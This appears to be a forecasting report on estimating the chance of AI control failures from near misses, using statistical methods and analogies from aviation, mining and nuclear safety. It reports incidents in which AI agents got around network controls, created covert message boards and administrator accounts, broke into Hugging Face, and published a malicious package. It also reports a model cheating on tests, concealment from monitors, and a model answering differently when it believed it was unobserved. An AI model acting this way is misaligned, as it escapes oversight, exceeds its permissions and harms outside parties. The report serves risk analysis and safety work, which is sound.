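Bouke's list gives a stronger result, with six dated events in the 15 months before April 2026 and 13 in the next four months. Under the same prior, a change at the start of April makes these counts about 640 times as likely as a constant rate does. Counting the three dated cases from Irregular's tests as one reduces the ratio to about 110. Dividing by 18, the number of points between months at which a change could have happened, still leaves ratios of at least 35 and 6.

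Something therefore probably changed in the spring of 2026, but it may not have been the near-miss rate. If activity multiplied by detection quadrupled from April, the ratio of 640 would fall to about 1.1, which is no real evidence that the rate changed. A fourfold increase is plausible because agents spread quickly during this period and developers searched recent records closely, but nobody has published the figures needed to check it.

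Changepoint detection in public incident records can also miss real changes. Abraham and colleagues ran the same algorithm on their two records of self-driving incidents. It found three changepoints in the AI Incident Database and five in California's mandatory reports, and only two matched. Adjusting for other factors can move a changepoint. Deepfake incidents in the database surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues placed the changepoint in March 2022.

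Some changes are gradual. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a smooth trend to their daily counts of scheming incidents and found growth of about 47% a month. After they controlled for the number of related posts and negative posts about AI, the estimate fell to about 27% a month. A changepoint model would approximate growth like this with a series of steps and might date the "change" to wherever the steps fit best.

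### Discounting old data

Even without a clear changepoint, last year's near misses may be weak evidence about this year's models. A simple remedy is to multiply the old count and the old exposure by a weight, w, between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, six reports in twelve months become three reports in six months. This keeps the old mean rate but lets new data change it more easily.

| Weight on old data (w) | Mean without correcting for activity and detection | Mean after correcting | 95% interval after correcting |
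|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.92 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.97 |

It is better to correct for activity and detection before deciding how much to discount older data. After the correction, the old and new periods agree, so discounting only widens the interval. If the data are left uncorrected, the result depends heavily on the choice of weight, and a forecaster who trusts only recent data will conclude that reports have quadrupled.

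Adjusting exposure, for example by counting three months as twelve, changes T but not the number of reports, while discounting changes both. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation* likewise notes that applying one weight to both the count and the exposure produces a different model.

The discount should depend more on changes in the models than on elapsed time. If w halves with each major release, data from three releases ago keep an eighth of their weight, whether those releases took six months or two years. The January 2026 incident is a good candidate for a heavy discount because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained on a significantly different mix of environments than it used for its later models.

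Older data deserve less weight because it is uncertain how well they reflect the current danger, which is a reason to widen the forecast in both directions. They can understate the danger as well as overstate it. For example, Mythos 5 did far worse in Anthropic's simulations than the older Opus 4.7.

### Errors that distort the result

The easiest mistake is probably to apply the same discount twice. Suppose a forecaster counts the three months as twelve to allow for more activity and better detection, then divides the six new reports by four because the comparison series rose fourfold. The update becomes (6 + 1.5) / 24, or 0.31, and the near-miss rate seems to have fallen by almost 40%. But the comparison series rose because of the same changes in activity and detection that the forecaster already allowed for.

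A forecaster can also double-count evidence when setting the weights. If they have already given harder searching a high starting weight because ordinary errors rose, they should not enter that rise again as a likelihood ratio. Entering the ratio of 8 twice in the worked example would raise the weight on activity and detection from 50% to 89%, and cut the weight on a higher near-miss rate from 12% to 3%. Evidence from different sources can overlap in the same way. For example, a news story and a company's blog post about the same log review are one piece of evidence.

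Treating linked reports as independent makes the burst look more informative than it is. If the six reports came from two faults that produced three each, and the forecaster assumed that earlier reports also came in threes, the ratio against no change would fall from 45 to about 3.6. The worked example allowed for dependence by including a shared fault among the explanations. A forecaster who does that should not also count the six reports as two in every column, because that would be another case of applying a discount twice.

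Relying on a single explanation may barely change the average forecast while greatly understating the chance of many near misses. The leading explanation, that activity increased and detection improved, gives a forecast of 3.3 near misses a month, close to the average of 3.5 across all four explanations. But it gives only about a 0.3% chance of 20 or more near misses in the next three months, compared with 7% after averaging over all four. Almost all of that difference comes from the 12% chance that the near-miss rate has quadrupled.

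## From near misses to the chance of a control failure

The worked example ended with a forecast of about 3.5 near misses a month, or roughly 40 a year. To turn this into the chance of a control failure, a forecaster needs the conditional failure probability, q, which is the chance that a given near miss would have become one. If near misses follow a Poisson process and each has the same independent chance of becoming a control failure, then:

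chance of at least one failure = 1 − exp(−expected near misses × q)

Expected near misses × q is the expected number of failures, and exp(−x) is the Poisson probability of no events when x are expected.

| q | Chance of a failure with 20 near misses a year | Chance of a failure with 40 near misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% |
| 10% | 86% | 98% |

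When the chance of a control failure is small, it is roughly proportional to both the number of near misses and q. Most of the uncertainty in the forecast comes from q, because a forecaster can usually estimate the number of near misses to within a factor of a few, while plausible values of q range over several powers of ten.

Even a forecaster who knows almost nothing about q can infer that twice as many near misses mean about twice the chance of a failure, as long as the new near misses are as dangerous as the old ones. To estimate the chance itself, the forecaster should average over the possible values of q. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, 40 near misses a year give an average chance of about 12%, about three times the chance if q is 0.1%.

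The formula overestimates the chance of at least one failure when failures are linked. With 40 near misses a year and a q of 1%, we would expect 0.4 failures a year. If one fault always caused two failures together, we would expect 0.2 pairs a year, and the chance of at least one failure would be 18% instead of the formula's 33%.

### Heinrich's ratio

The simplest way to estimate q is to borrow a ratio from another field. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle. If one AI near miss in 300 became a control failure, 40 near misses a year would give a 12% chance of at least one failure that year.

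Later researchers have found little reason to treat 300:29:1 as a constant. According to Fred Manuele, whose criticism is described in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Nobody can check the original figures, because the data are no longer available. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites a healthcare study that found no fixed ratio, although several other studies did find proportions of this kind.

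Manuele's deeper objection is that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so they can happen without warning from smaller incidents. In the AI record, for example, the incomplete visa applications and the break-ins were very different kinds of event. A developer that stopped its models from submitting forms to the wrong website would have fewer near misses, but a serious break-in would not be much less likely.

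Minor incidents can still help to predict serious ones. Yorio and Moore followed more than 25,000 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The link was stronger for more severe incidents. But whether the results formed a neat triangle depended on how they grouped injuries by severity.

Even the incidents without injuries in that study were serious, because US mines must report events such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. The AI equivalent would be a break-in that caused no lasting harm, not a failed attempt to leave a test environment. The mining study therefore supports using serious near misses to compare risk between laboratories, or at one laboratory over time, but not applying a ratio from mines to AI.

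### Near misses without a disaster

None of the near misses of 2026 became a control failure, which is some evidence that q is low. Bayesian statistics can turn that evidence into an estimate, but the estimate also depends on a prior, which describes what the forecaster believed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior is a common default for someone with little information. It has the same effect on the average as having already seen one near miss that counted as half a failure. After n near misses and no failures, the estimate is:

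q = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Six near misses in a year without a failure give an estimated q of 7.1%. If near misses continue at six a year, we expect 0.43 failures in the next year. If a look-back search then finds another 14 near misses from the same year, making 20, the estimate of q falls to 2.4%, and the expected number of failures rises to 0.48.

The number of known near misses has more than tripled, but the expected number of failures has risen by only about a tenth. The 14 hidden near misses also did no serious harm, so each near miss must have been less dangerous than the forecaster thought, which nearly offsets the higher count.

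The result is very different if the forecaster expects near misses to rise from six last year to 20 next year because they have become more common. The estimate of q is still 7.1%, since only six near misses have passed without a failure, but the expected number of failures rises to 1.4. An increase from 6 to 20 near misses can leave the forecast almost unchanged or more than triple it, depending on whether developers are finding more near misses or their systems are causing more.

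Both the cancellation and the size of the forecast depend heavily on the prior. The table compares four priors, each described by the number of failures and near misses it is equivalent to.

| Prior | Expected failures a year after 6 harmless near misses | Expected failures a year after 20 harmless near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 2 near misses | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 in 1 (Jeffreys) | 0.43 | 0.48 |
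| 0.1 in 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 in 500 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

With any of the first three priors, the extra near misses make little difference to the forecast, though it ranges from about 0.1 failures a year to almost one depending on the prior. The cancellation occurs because these priors assume very little knowledge of q. The last prior describes a forecaster who already has good evidence that q is about 0.1%. Another 14 harmless near misses hardly change that forecaster's estimate of q, so the expected number of failures more than triples.

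A few dozen near misses give only a rough estimate of q, the chance that a near miss becomes a control failure. If none of 20 near misses becomes a failure, we can rule out only values of q above about 14%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, ruling out values above 1% would take about 300 near misses without a failure, and ruling out values above 0.1% would take about 3,000. These figures assume that the near misses are independent and equally likely to become failures.

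### The encounters before the Washington collision

The collision at Washington in January 2025 followed far more near misses than that. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), confirms the count of 15,214 close encounters from October 2021 to December 2024 and gives two smaller counts for aircraft that came closer. The next table applies the Jeffreys prior to each count, as a forecaster could have done at the end of 2024, after 39 months without a collision.

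| Definition of a close encounter | Encounters | Estimate of q | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude | 15,214 | 1 in 30,430 | 0.15 |
| Within 600 feet and 400 feet of altitude | 210 | 1 in 422 | 0.15 |
| Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet of altitude | 85 | 1 in 172 | 0.15 |

The forecast in every row is about a 14% chance of a collision in the next year. It has almost nothing to do with the encounters, so the collision a month later doesn't show that the method worked. When there are many near misses and no accidents, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected number of accidents per year close to half an accident divided by the length of the record in years, which here is 0.5 / 3.25, or 0.15. An airport with only a hundred close encounters over the same period would have had almost the same forecast.

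The table also shows why a forecaster must use the same definition for q and the number of near misses. Multiplying the 390 encounters a month under the widest definition by the narrowest definition's q of 1 in 172 would predict more than two collisions a month. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, for example by estimating q from break-ins and applying it to the tens of thousands of lesser cases in the Axios report.

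Aviation officials had not settled on a definition of a close encounter either. Price (2026), who heads the NTSB's safety data group, reports in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish a database of encounters that meet it.

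A different measure would have made the airport look safer than most. Airliners carry a system that detects a likely collision and instructs the pilot to climb or descend. NTSB investigators found 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights near Washington, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system doesn't give them to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the measure had no data from the part of the approach where the two aircraft collided, at about 278 feet. Homendy told Congress that the crew received only a general traffic warning, about 20 seconds before impact.

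### Event trees

Someone who looked at how the routes crossed could have found the danger without counting encounters. A helicopter flying at its 200-foot limit along the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. Of 523 helicopter flights along the stretch of the route that included the collision site, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The value of q was clearly much higher for an encounter there than the average for all 15,214 encounters.

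An event tree is a systematic way to make this kind of estimate. An analyst starts with something that went wrong, lists the barriers that could still prevent an accident, and estimates the chance that each one fails, given the failures that have already happened. The product of these probabilities is the chance of the accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used event trees to analyse near misses since it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff review every event report that nuclear plants must file. If something has triggered an emergency, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, which is the nuclear equivalent of q. If equipment was broken but nothing triggered an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the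 probability of core damage while it lasted.

The programme generally counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million. It calls the event important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. For many events, staff use a range, such as one in a million to one in 100,000, instead of an exact figure. Ranges like these would also suit AI incidents, because nobody can estimate their probabilities precisely.

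Most reports turn out to matter little. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) describes how staff narrowed 165 reports to 24 for closer analysis. Nine of these were precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection. The events they rejected included a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which burned for 41 minutes, shut down the reactor and cut part of its outside power supply. Staff estimated the probability of core damage at six in a million, below the higher threshold that applies to such events at that plant. A dramatic incident can have a very low q when several independent barriers remain.

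The risk is also concentrated in very few events. The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. An older record is even more uneven. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that of 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005, only 262 had a risk above one in a million, but three of those had a risk above one in ten.

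A plain count can therefore be a poor measure of the danger. Hunter also reports an index that adds up the risk from each year's precursors, so one severe event can outweigh dozens of mild ones. A forecaster could do the same for AI by estimating q separately for each near miss and adding the results. The total is the expected number of failures, and it can be used instead of multiplying the number of near misses by an average q.

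The next table gives an invented example of an AI agent that has started to attack a real outside system. The example assumes that severe harm follows if all four barriers fail.

| Barrier | Usual chance of failing | Chance used for this near miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the problem and stops | 50% | 100%, because it continued |
| The developer's monitoring blocks the attack | 10% | 100%, because staff had switched it off |
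| The target's security team stops the attack | 50% | 50% |
| The developer shuts the agent down in time | 4% | 4% |
| All four fail | 0.1% | 2% |

In this near miss, the target's security team stopped the attack, but the table still lists a 50% chance of that barrier failing. If barriers that held were assigned a zero chance of failing, q would be zero for every near miss, because something always stops a near miss from becoming a disaster. The analyst therefore treats the observed failures as certain and estimates how likely the remaining barriers were to fail.

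The weakest part of the calculation is usually the assumption about how the barriers are connected. An attack that is too fast for the target's security team may also be too fast for the developer. If the developer fails in 40% of such cases instead of 4%, q rises from 2% to 20%.

Nuclear analysts have detailed models of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI monitors or emergency shutdowns, so the percentages in an AI event tree are mostly judgements. The method is still useful because the forecaster has to state each judgement separately. Someone who thinks the 50% for the target's security team is too low can change that number and see how much the result changes.

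### Extrapolating from the most severe cases

When there have been no disasters, the closest calls can indicate how likely one is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, to predict from a small test whether a model would do something dangerous when many more people used it.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a tiny chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues measured this chance for each request and found a regular pattern in the highest values. If we write the highest probability as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks toward zero by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

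Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
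| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer that tested 1,000 requests would probably see no dangerous answers, but it could still forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 requests would produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test rather than to only two points.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead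 of just the riskiest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

These results are encouraging given how uncertain q is, but they depend on conditions that AI incidents do not meet. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, while agents keep encountering new tasks, tools and targets. Jones and colleagues could also generate as many requests as they wanted, whereas the public record contains a few dozen serious near misses.

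Developers could partly overcome the shortage by rerunning each near miss many times from a point before the danger passed. A near miss that ends in severe simulated harm in 5% of reruns is much more worrying than one that never does. Anthropic's reruns with its internal research model are a step in this direction. The model usually continued its attack in the reruns, so an estimate of q based only on the real incident, in which it stopped, would have been too low.

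However, these reruns measured only whether the model continued, not whether anyone would have stopped it. A full estimate of q would require simulating the target's defences and the developer's response, using a model that behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

Forecasters without access to a model can extrapolate from the severity of past near misses. Around Washington, helicopters on two routes came within 1,000 feet of airliners 65.6 times a month and within 500 feet 5.6 times a month, so halving the distance made encounters about 12 times rarer. If each further halving had the same effect, aircraft would come within 125 feet of each other about once every two years, and within 63 feet about once every 24 years.

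Since the centres of two aircraft can be dozens of feet apart when they collide, this calculation suggests that a collision was a realistic possibility. But the result changes twelvefold depending on which of the two distances counts as a collision, and two data points are too few to show whether the pattern holds at close range. Pilots who see each other will turn away, which makes very close encounters rarer, but the 75-foot gap between the helicopter route and the approach to runway 33 would make them more common.

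There is no natural measure of how close an AI incident came to a control failure. A forecaster could use the number of systems an agent entered, the amount of data it took or how long it operated before anyone stopped it. Extrapolating from any of these assumes that a control failure would be a larger version of past near misses, so it would miss a new kind of failure, such as an agent copying itself to machines that its developer can't reach.

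### How q changes with capability and oversight

Every method so far estimates q from past near misses, but AI systems change much faster than mines or nuclear plants. A more capable agent may do more damage before anyone notices and may be harder to shut down. Suppose q is 0.1% today and doubles with each of the next three model releases. Forty near misses a year would then mean a 27% annual chance of a control failure, up from 3.9% now. Last year's near misses would not reveal the increase, because they involved older models.

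Better oversight can lower q. Srivastava and Sah argue that once an AI system has made an error, the chance of harm is the chance that the error takes effect before anyone prevents it. Developers can reduce this chance by detecting errors sooner, letting staff override the system and making emergency shutdowns faster.

Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a configuration error caused new software to place orders automatically. They estimate that shutdown controls and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. Their claim that these controls would have reduced the expected loss is convincing, but they assumed the numbers behind the estimate, including a fall in the chance of harm from 90% to 15%. We also can't tell from one disaster how often similar errors are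 caught in time.

The conditions in which near misses happen matter for the same reason. Anthropic's four incidents took place in tests that left out the safeguards it builds into its released models. Anthropic found that the cyberattack safeguards in one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An estimate of q from these tests could therefore be too high for ordinary use. It could also be too low, because deployed agents may have access to more valuable systems than test agents do.

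### What a near miss reveals about the barriers

A near miss is evidence that something dangerous happened, which raises the forecast chance of a control failure, and that some barrier worked, which lowers it. The net effect depends on which of the two the forecaster was less sure about.

Suppose a forecaster expects one dangerous situation a year. The final barrier might be strong, with a 1% chance of failing, or weak, with a 50% chance, and the forecaster considers these equally likely. The average chance of failing is 25.5%, so the expected number of failures is about 0.26 a year. Then a near miss occurs and the barrier holds. This is about twice as likely with a strong barrier, so the average chance of failing drops to about 17%. The effect on the forecast depends on how much the near miss also raises the expected number of dangerous situations:

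| Dangerous situations expected a year after the near miss | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.52 |

After a near miss, a forecaster who already knew that dangerous situations were common should be slightly reassured, while one who had thought them very rare should be more worried. A forecaster whose view was in between should barely change their forecast.

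One success is weak evidence that a barrier is strong. If the same barrier held five times in a row, the odds that it was strong would rise to about 30 to 1. The near misses of 2026 provide little evidence of this kind, because different barriers stopped them. Hugging Face's security team ended one, a volunteer who refused to approve malicious code helped contain another, and a model's own decision ended a third.

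Some barriers also held only for a while. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its malicious package, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number, but failed. It then found a free email provider that the registry had not blocked. The registry later removed the package, but some systems had already installed it. A forecaster should count these barriers as partly successful, since they delayed the model and limited the damage but didn't prevent harm.

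### Systems that hide their actions

Known near misses may be safer than unknown ones. If a system hides what it is doing, the incident is less likely to enter the record, which lowers the detection probability, d, and operators are less likely to stop the system in time, which raises q.

Suppose there are 40 near misses in a year. In 36 of them the system acts openly, and q is 0.1%. In the other four it hides its actions, and q is 10%. The true chance of a control failure is about 37%, but people who find only the 36 open cases will estimate it at about 3.5%. Adjusting the count to 40 for imperfect detection hardly helps, because with q still at 0.1% the estimate rises only to 3.9%.

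Bouke treats concealment as a problem of missing data and distinguishes monitors that only record what an agent does from monitors that can also stop it. With the first kind, concealment makes attempts and escapes look rarer than they are but doesn't change how often they happen. With the second, it also makes escapes more likely. An analyst who didn't separate the two cases could mistake a gap in the records for a safer system, or overlook a monitor that had stopped working.

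Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. The models also worked alone and did not pursue goals beyond the tasks they were given. These findings are reassuring about those incidents, but four cases are too few to show that concealment is rare. Even if the four were a random sample of all similar incidents, the findings would be consistent with concealment in up to about half of all such incidents.

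The four incidents were not a random sample either, because Anthropic could study only incidents that it had found. It searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, which a model trying to hide its activity might have disguised or avoided leaving. Anthropic might therefore have found the same four incidents even if there had been others in which a model concealed its actions.

Anthropic also found that when researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its incident afterwards, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Anthropic's studies of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Both findings are reasons not to rely on a model's own account when estimating q, though neither shows that the model tried to hide the attack.

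## What a laboratory should do before the explanation is settled

Staff who receive an alert usually have to decide how to respond long before anyone can estimate q well. OpenAI's staff faced that decision twice in the two weeks before their agents broke into Hugging Face.

The first signs came even earlier, around May 26, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed internet access the company had not allowed. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network for open connections. OpenAI reports that staff traced this to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

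After the service crashed on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and cleared the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that by July 6 the company believed it had fixed the problem. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board, which on-call staff had found nine days earlier. Tests resumed on July 7, and the break-in began four days later.

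### When a pause is worth its cost

A laboratory should pause if:

chance that the pause prevents a failure > cost of the pause / loss from the failure

If a failure would do fifty times as much harm as the pause, the threshold probability for pausing is 1/50, or 2%, and if it would do a thousand times as much, the threshold is 0.1%. Stopping one evaluation for a week does far less harm than stopping all training for a week, so the same evidence can justify stopping the evaluation but not the training.

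The chance that a pause prevents a failure is smaller than the chance of a failure. A laboratory that stops for a week and then restarts its tests unchanged has probably only postponed the danger. To prevent a failure, it has to use the time, for example to search its logs or repair a fault.

The rule works for any outcome a laboratory wants to avoid. In late June, the relevant outcome for OpenAI was a break-in at an outside company, which is less serious than a control failure but still much worse than going a few days without one evaluation.

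### The decisions of June 27 and July 6

By June 27, OpenAI had seen agents misuse the package service twice, in late May and again that day. As far as anyone knew, neither episode had led to an outside break-in. Based on those two episodes, the Jeffreys prior gives a 17% chance that another would lead to a break-in (0.5 / 3). The other percentages in this table are rough judgements.

| | June 27 | July 6 |
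|---|---|---|
| Agents get around the network controls in the next week | 90% | 30% |
| If so, they break into an outside system | 17% | 17% |
| A pause would prevent that break-in | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that a pause prevents a break-in | 8% | 4% |

Both results are above the 2% threshold, so the rule favours a pause on each date. On June 27, the 17% could have been as low as about 4% and the rule would still have favoured a pause. On July 6, restarting the tests made sense only if staff put the chance of agents getting around the repair below 15%. An estimate that low would have been optimistic, since the repair had left the agents just as likely to look for new routes.

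Agents had started using a package service to get around network controls too recently for anyone to have seen hundreds of harmless episodes like these. A forecaster with that much evidence could have put the probability closer to 0.1%, instead of 17%, and let the tests run.

Knowing what happened makes it easy to be too confident about these numbers. One safeguard is to use only what staff knew at the time. On June 27, they had not yet discovered that agents had taken administrator control the day before. Another is to ask how many similar alerts came to nothing. With a 2% threshold, stopping is worthwhile only if it would prevent a break-in after at least one in 50 such alerts. OpenAI's report doesn't give their number. The company concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

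A pause on June 27 might not have protected Hugging Face either. OpenAI had trained its research model while the message board and the route to the internet were open, so the model may already have learned to use them. The agents might have got around the July repair just as quickly if staff had made it a week earlier.

### When a quick search is worth more than debate

After a burst of near misses, colleagues may disagree about whether the systems have become more dangerous or people are just finding more near misses. The disagreement matters only if resolving it could change the decision. Suppose a laboratory will pause for a week if doing so has more than a 2% chance of preventing a failure. Suppose also that this chance is 6% if the systems have become more dangerous and 0.5% if they haven't. The laboratory should then pause if the probability that they have become more dangerous is above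 27%. Colleagues who put that probability at 40% and 80% should both support a pause.

A look-back search can settle more than debate can because it adds new evidence. The next table shows the maximum value of a search, assuming it always identifies the right explanation.

| Probability that systems are more dangerous | Chance that a pause prevents a failure | Best decision without a search | Value of a perfect search, in week-long pauses |
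|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | Continue | 0.10 |
| 30% | 2.2% | Pause | 0.53 |
| 80% | 4.9% | Pause | 0.15 |

Stopping for one day to search is equivalent to about 0.14 of a week-long pause. The search is clearly worthwhile at 30%, where the decision is close, but not at 5%. At 30%, a search that identified the right explanation only 90% of the time would still be worth 0.41 of a pause.

A day is a realistic time limit for the search, because Anthropic's first look-back search found three incidents in that time. On June 27, an even narrower check of who had administrator rights on the package service might have been enough to reveal how far the problem had gone, because agents had created two administrator accounts there the day before. Staff didn't find evidence of an unauthorised account until July 5, after the crash.

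### Measures short of a pause

A laboratory could give agents a legitimate way to give up on a task. Bouke cites an experiment in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of programming tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person instead. The result doesn't show whether the model would cheat as rarely in a cybersecurity test, but adding such an option takes little work.

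Shorter runs also reduce the danger, and Bouke gives a formula for the longest run that keeps the total chance of escape below a chosen level. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of escaping at each step and never stops early, it can take 512 steps before that total exceeds 5%. At 0.5% per step, it can take only ten, which is too few for most tests, so a laboratory would do better to pause. The formula assumes that agents don't take more risks when they know they are running out of steps.

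### What the laboratories did

OpenAI acted quickly once it had linked its agents to Hugging Face. On July 20, it blocked the evaluation from running. On July 23, it believed it had shut down every model in the research model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29. It ended all training and use of the research model itself on July 25.

The company also delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. It hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

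OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff who are paged about a severe alert cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have favoured a pause if the monitors had rated the alert as severe. Pausing within an hour would also have been fast enough to limit the damage in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers.

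Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before restarting the tests, it added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Before every evaluation, outside testers must now check that the test environment is sealed. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable and to have the model try to break out under close supervision beforehand. These steps address both the barriers and what leads agents to test them, so the pause is more likely to have prevented incidents than a delay alone would be.

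### Warning levels

A laboratory can decide in advance which events should trigger a response, so that tired staff don't have to work it out during an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research group, offers a scale that could help. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines six levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
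| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same kind |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more warning behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2. Its reasons were that the incidents had spread from test environments to real systems and that all of them involved agents acquiring resources without permission.

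Other ratings are possible under the same definitions. Bouke classifies nearly all of these incidents as occurring in testing or training, which could put them at Level 1. But IST found three warning behaviours in the UK case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which is one of the conditions for Level 4, though the definition does not specify whether all of the conditions must hold. IST also published its rating on August 6, before most of the later disclosures, which might support Level 3.

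IST's scale is useful for describing incidents, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that a higher level means a higher near-miss rate. A search that uncovers old incidents can raise the level even if the systems have become safer. The levels also aren't tied to particular actions, so a laboratory would need to add its own, such as stopping an evaluation as soon as an agent reaches an outside system.

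### Why a near miss can make people bolder

People may feel safer after a near miss because nothing terrible happened. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers treat such events as successes and therefore learn little from them. In one experiment, students earned payoffs for operating a simulated vehicle from day to day, with estimates of the damage its wheels could suffer. Two groups received the same data on past failures, but only one also read about a near miss, so the experiment tests whether the near miss changes people's choices when the failure statistics stay the same.

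*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Participants ranged from people with little experience of such hazards to experts. According to the paper's summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

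In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes the effect mainly to how bad people imagine the consequences would be, and less to a change in how likely they think the event is. If a quiet month leads managers to see a failure as ten times as bad as a pause instead of fifty, the probability of failure at which they would pause rises from 2% to 10%, even if their forecast hasn't changed. Before an alert arrives, a laboratory should therefore agree on how much worse a failure would be than a pause.

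Near misses can be a good reason for reassurance if they show that a barrier is strong, but the people in these studies were reassured even though only chance had prevented harm. An incident report can help by describing what stopped the event and what would probably have happened otherwise. We don't know whether this kind of reassurance influenced OpenAI's staff on June 27, because the company's report doesn't include their reasons. An article published by AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, describes a similar problem, in which most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens.

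### Alarm fatigue

Staff who respond to too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using.

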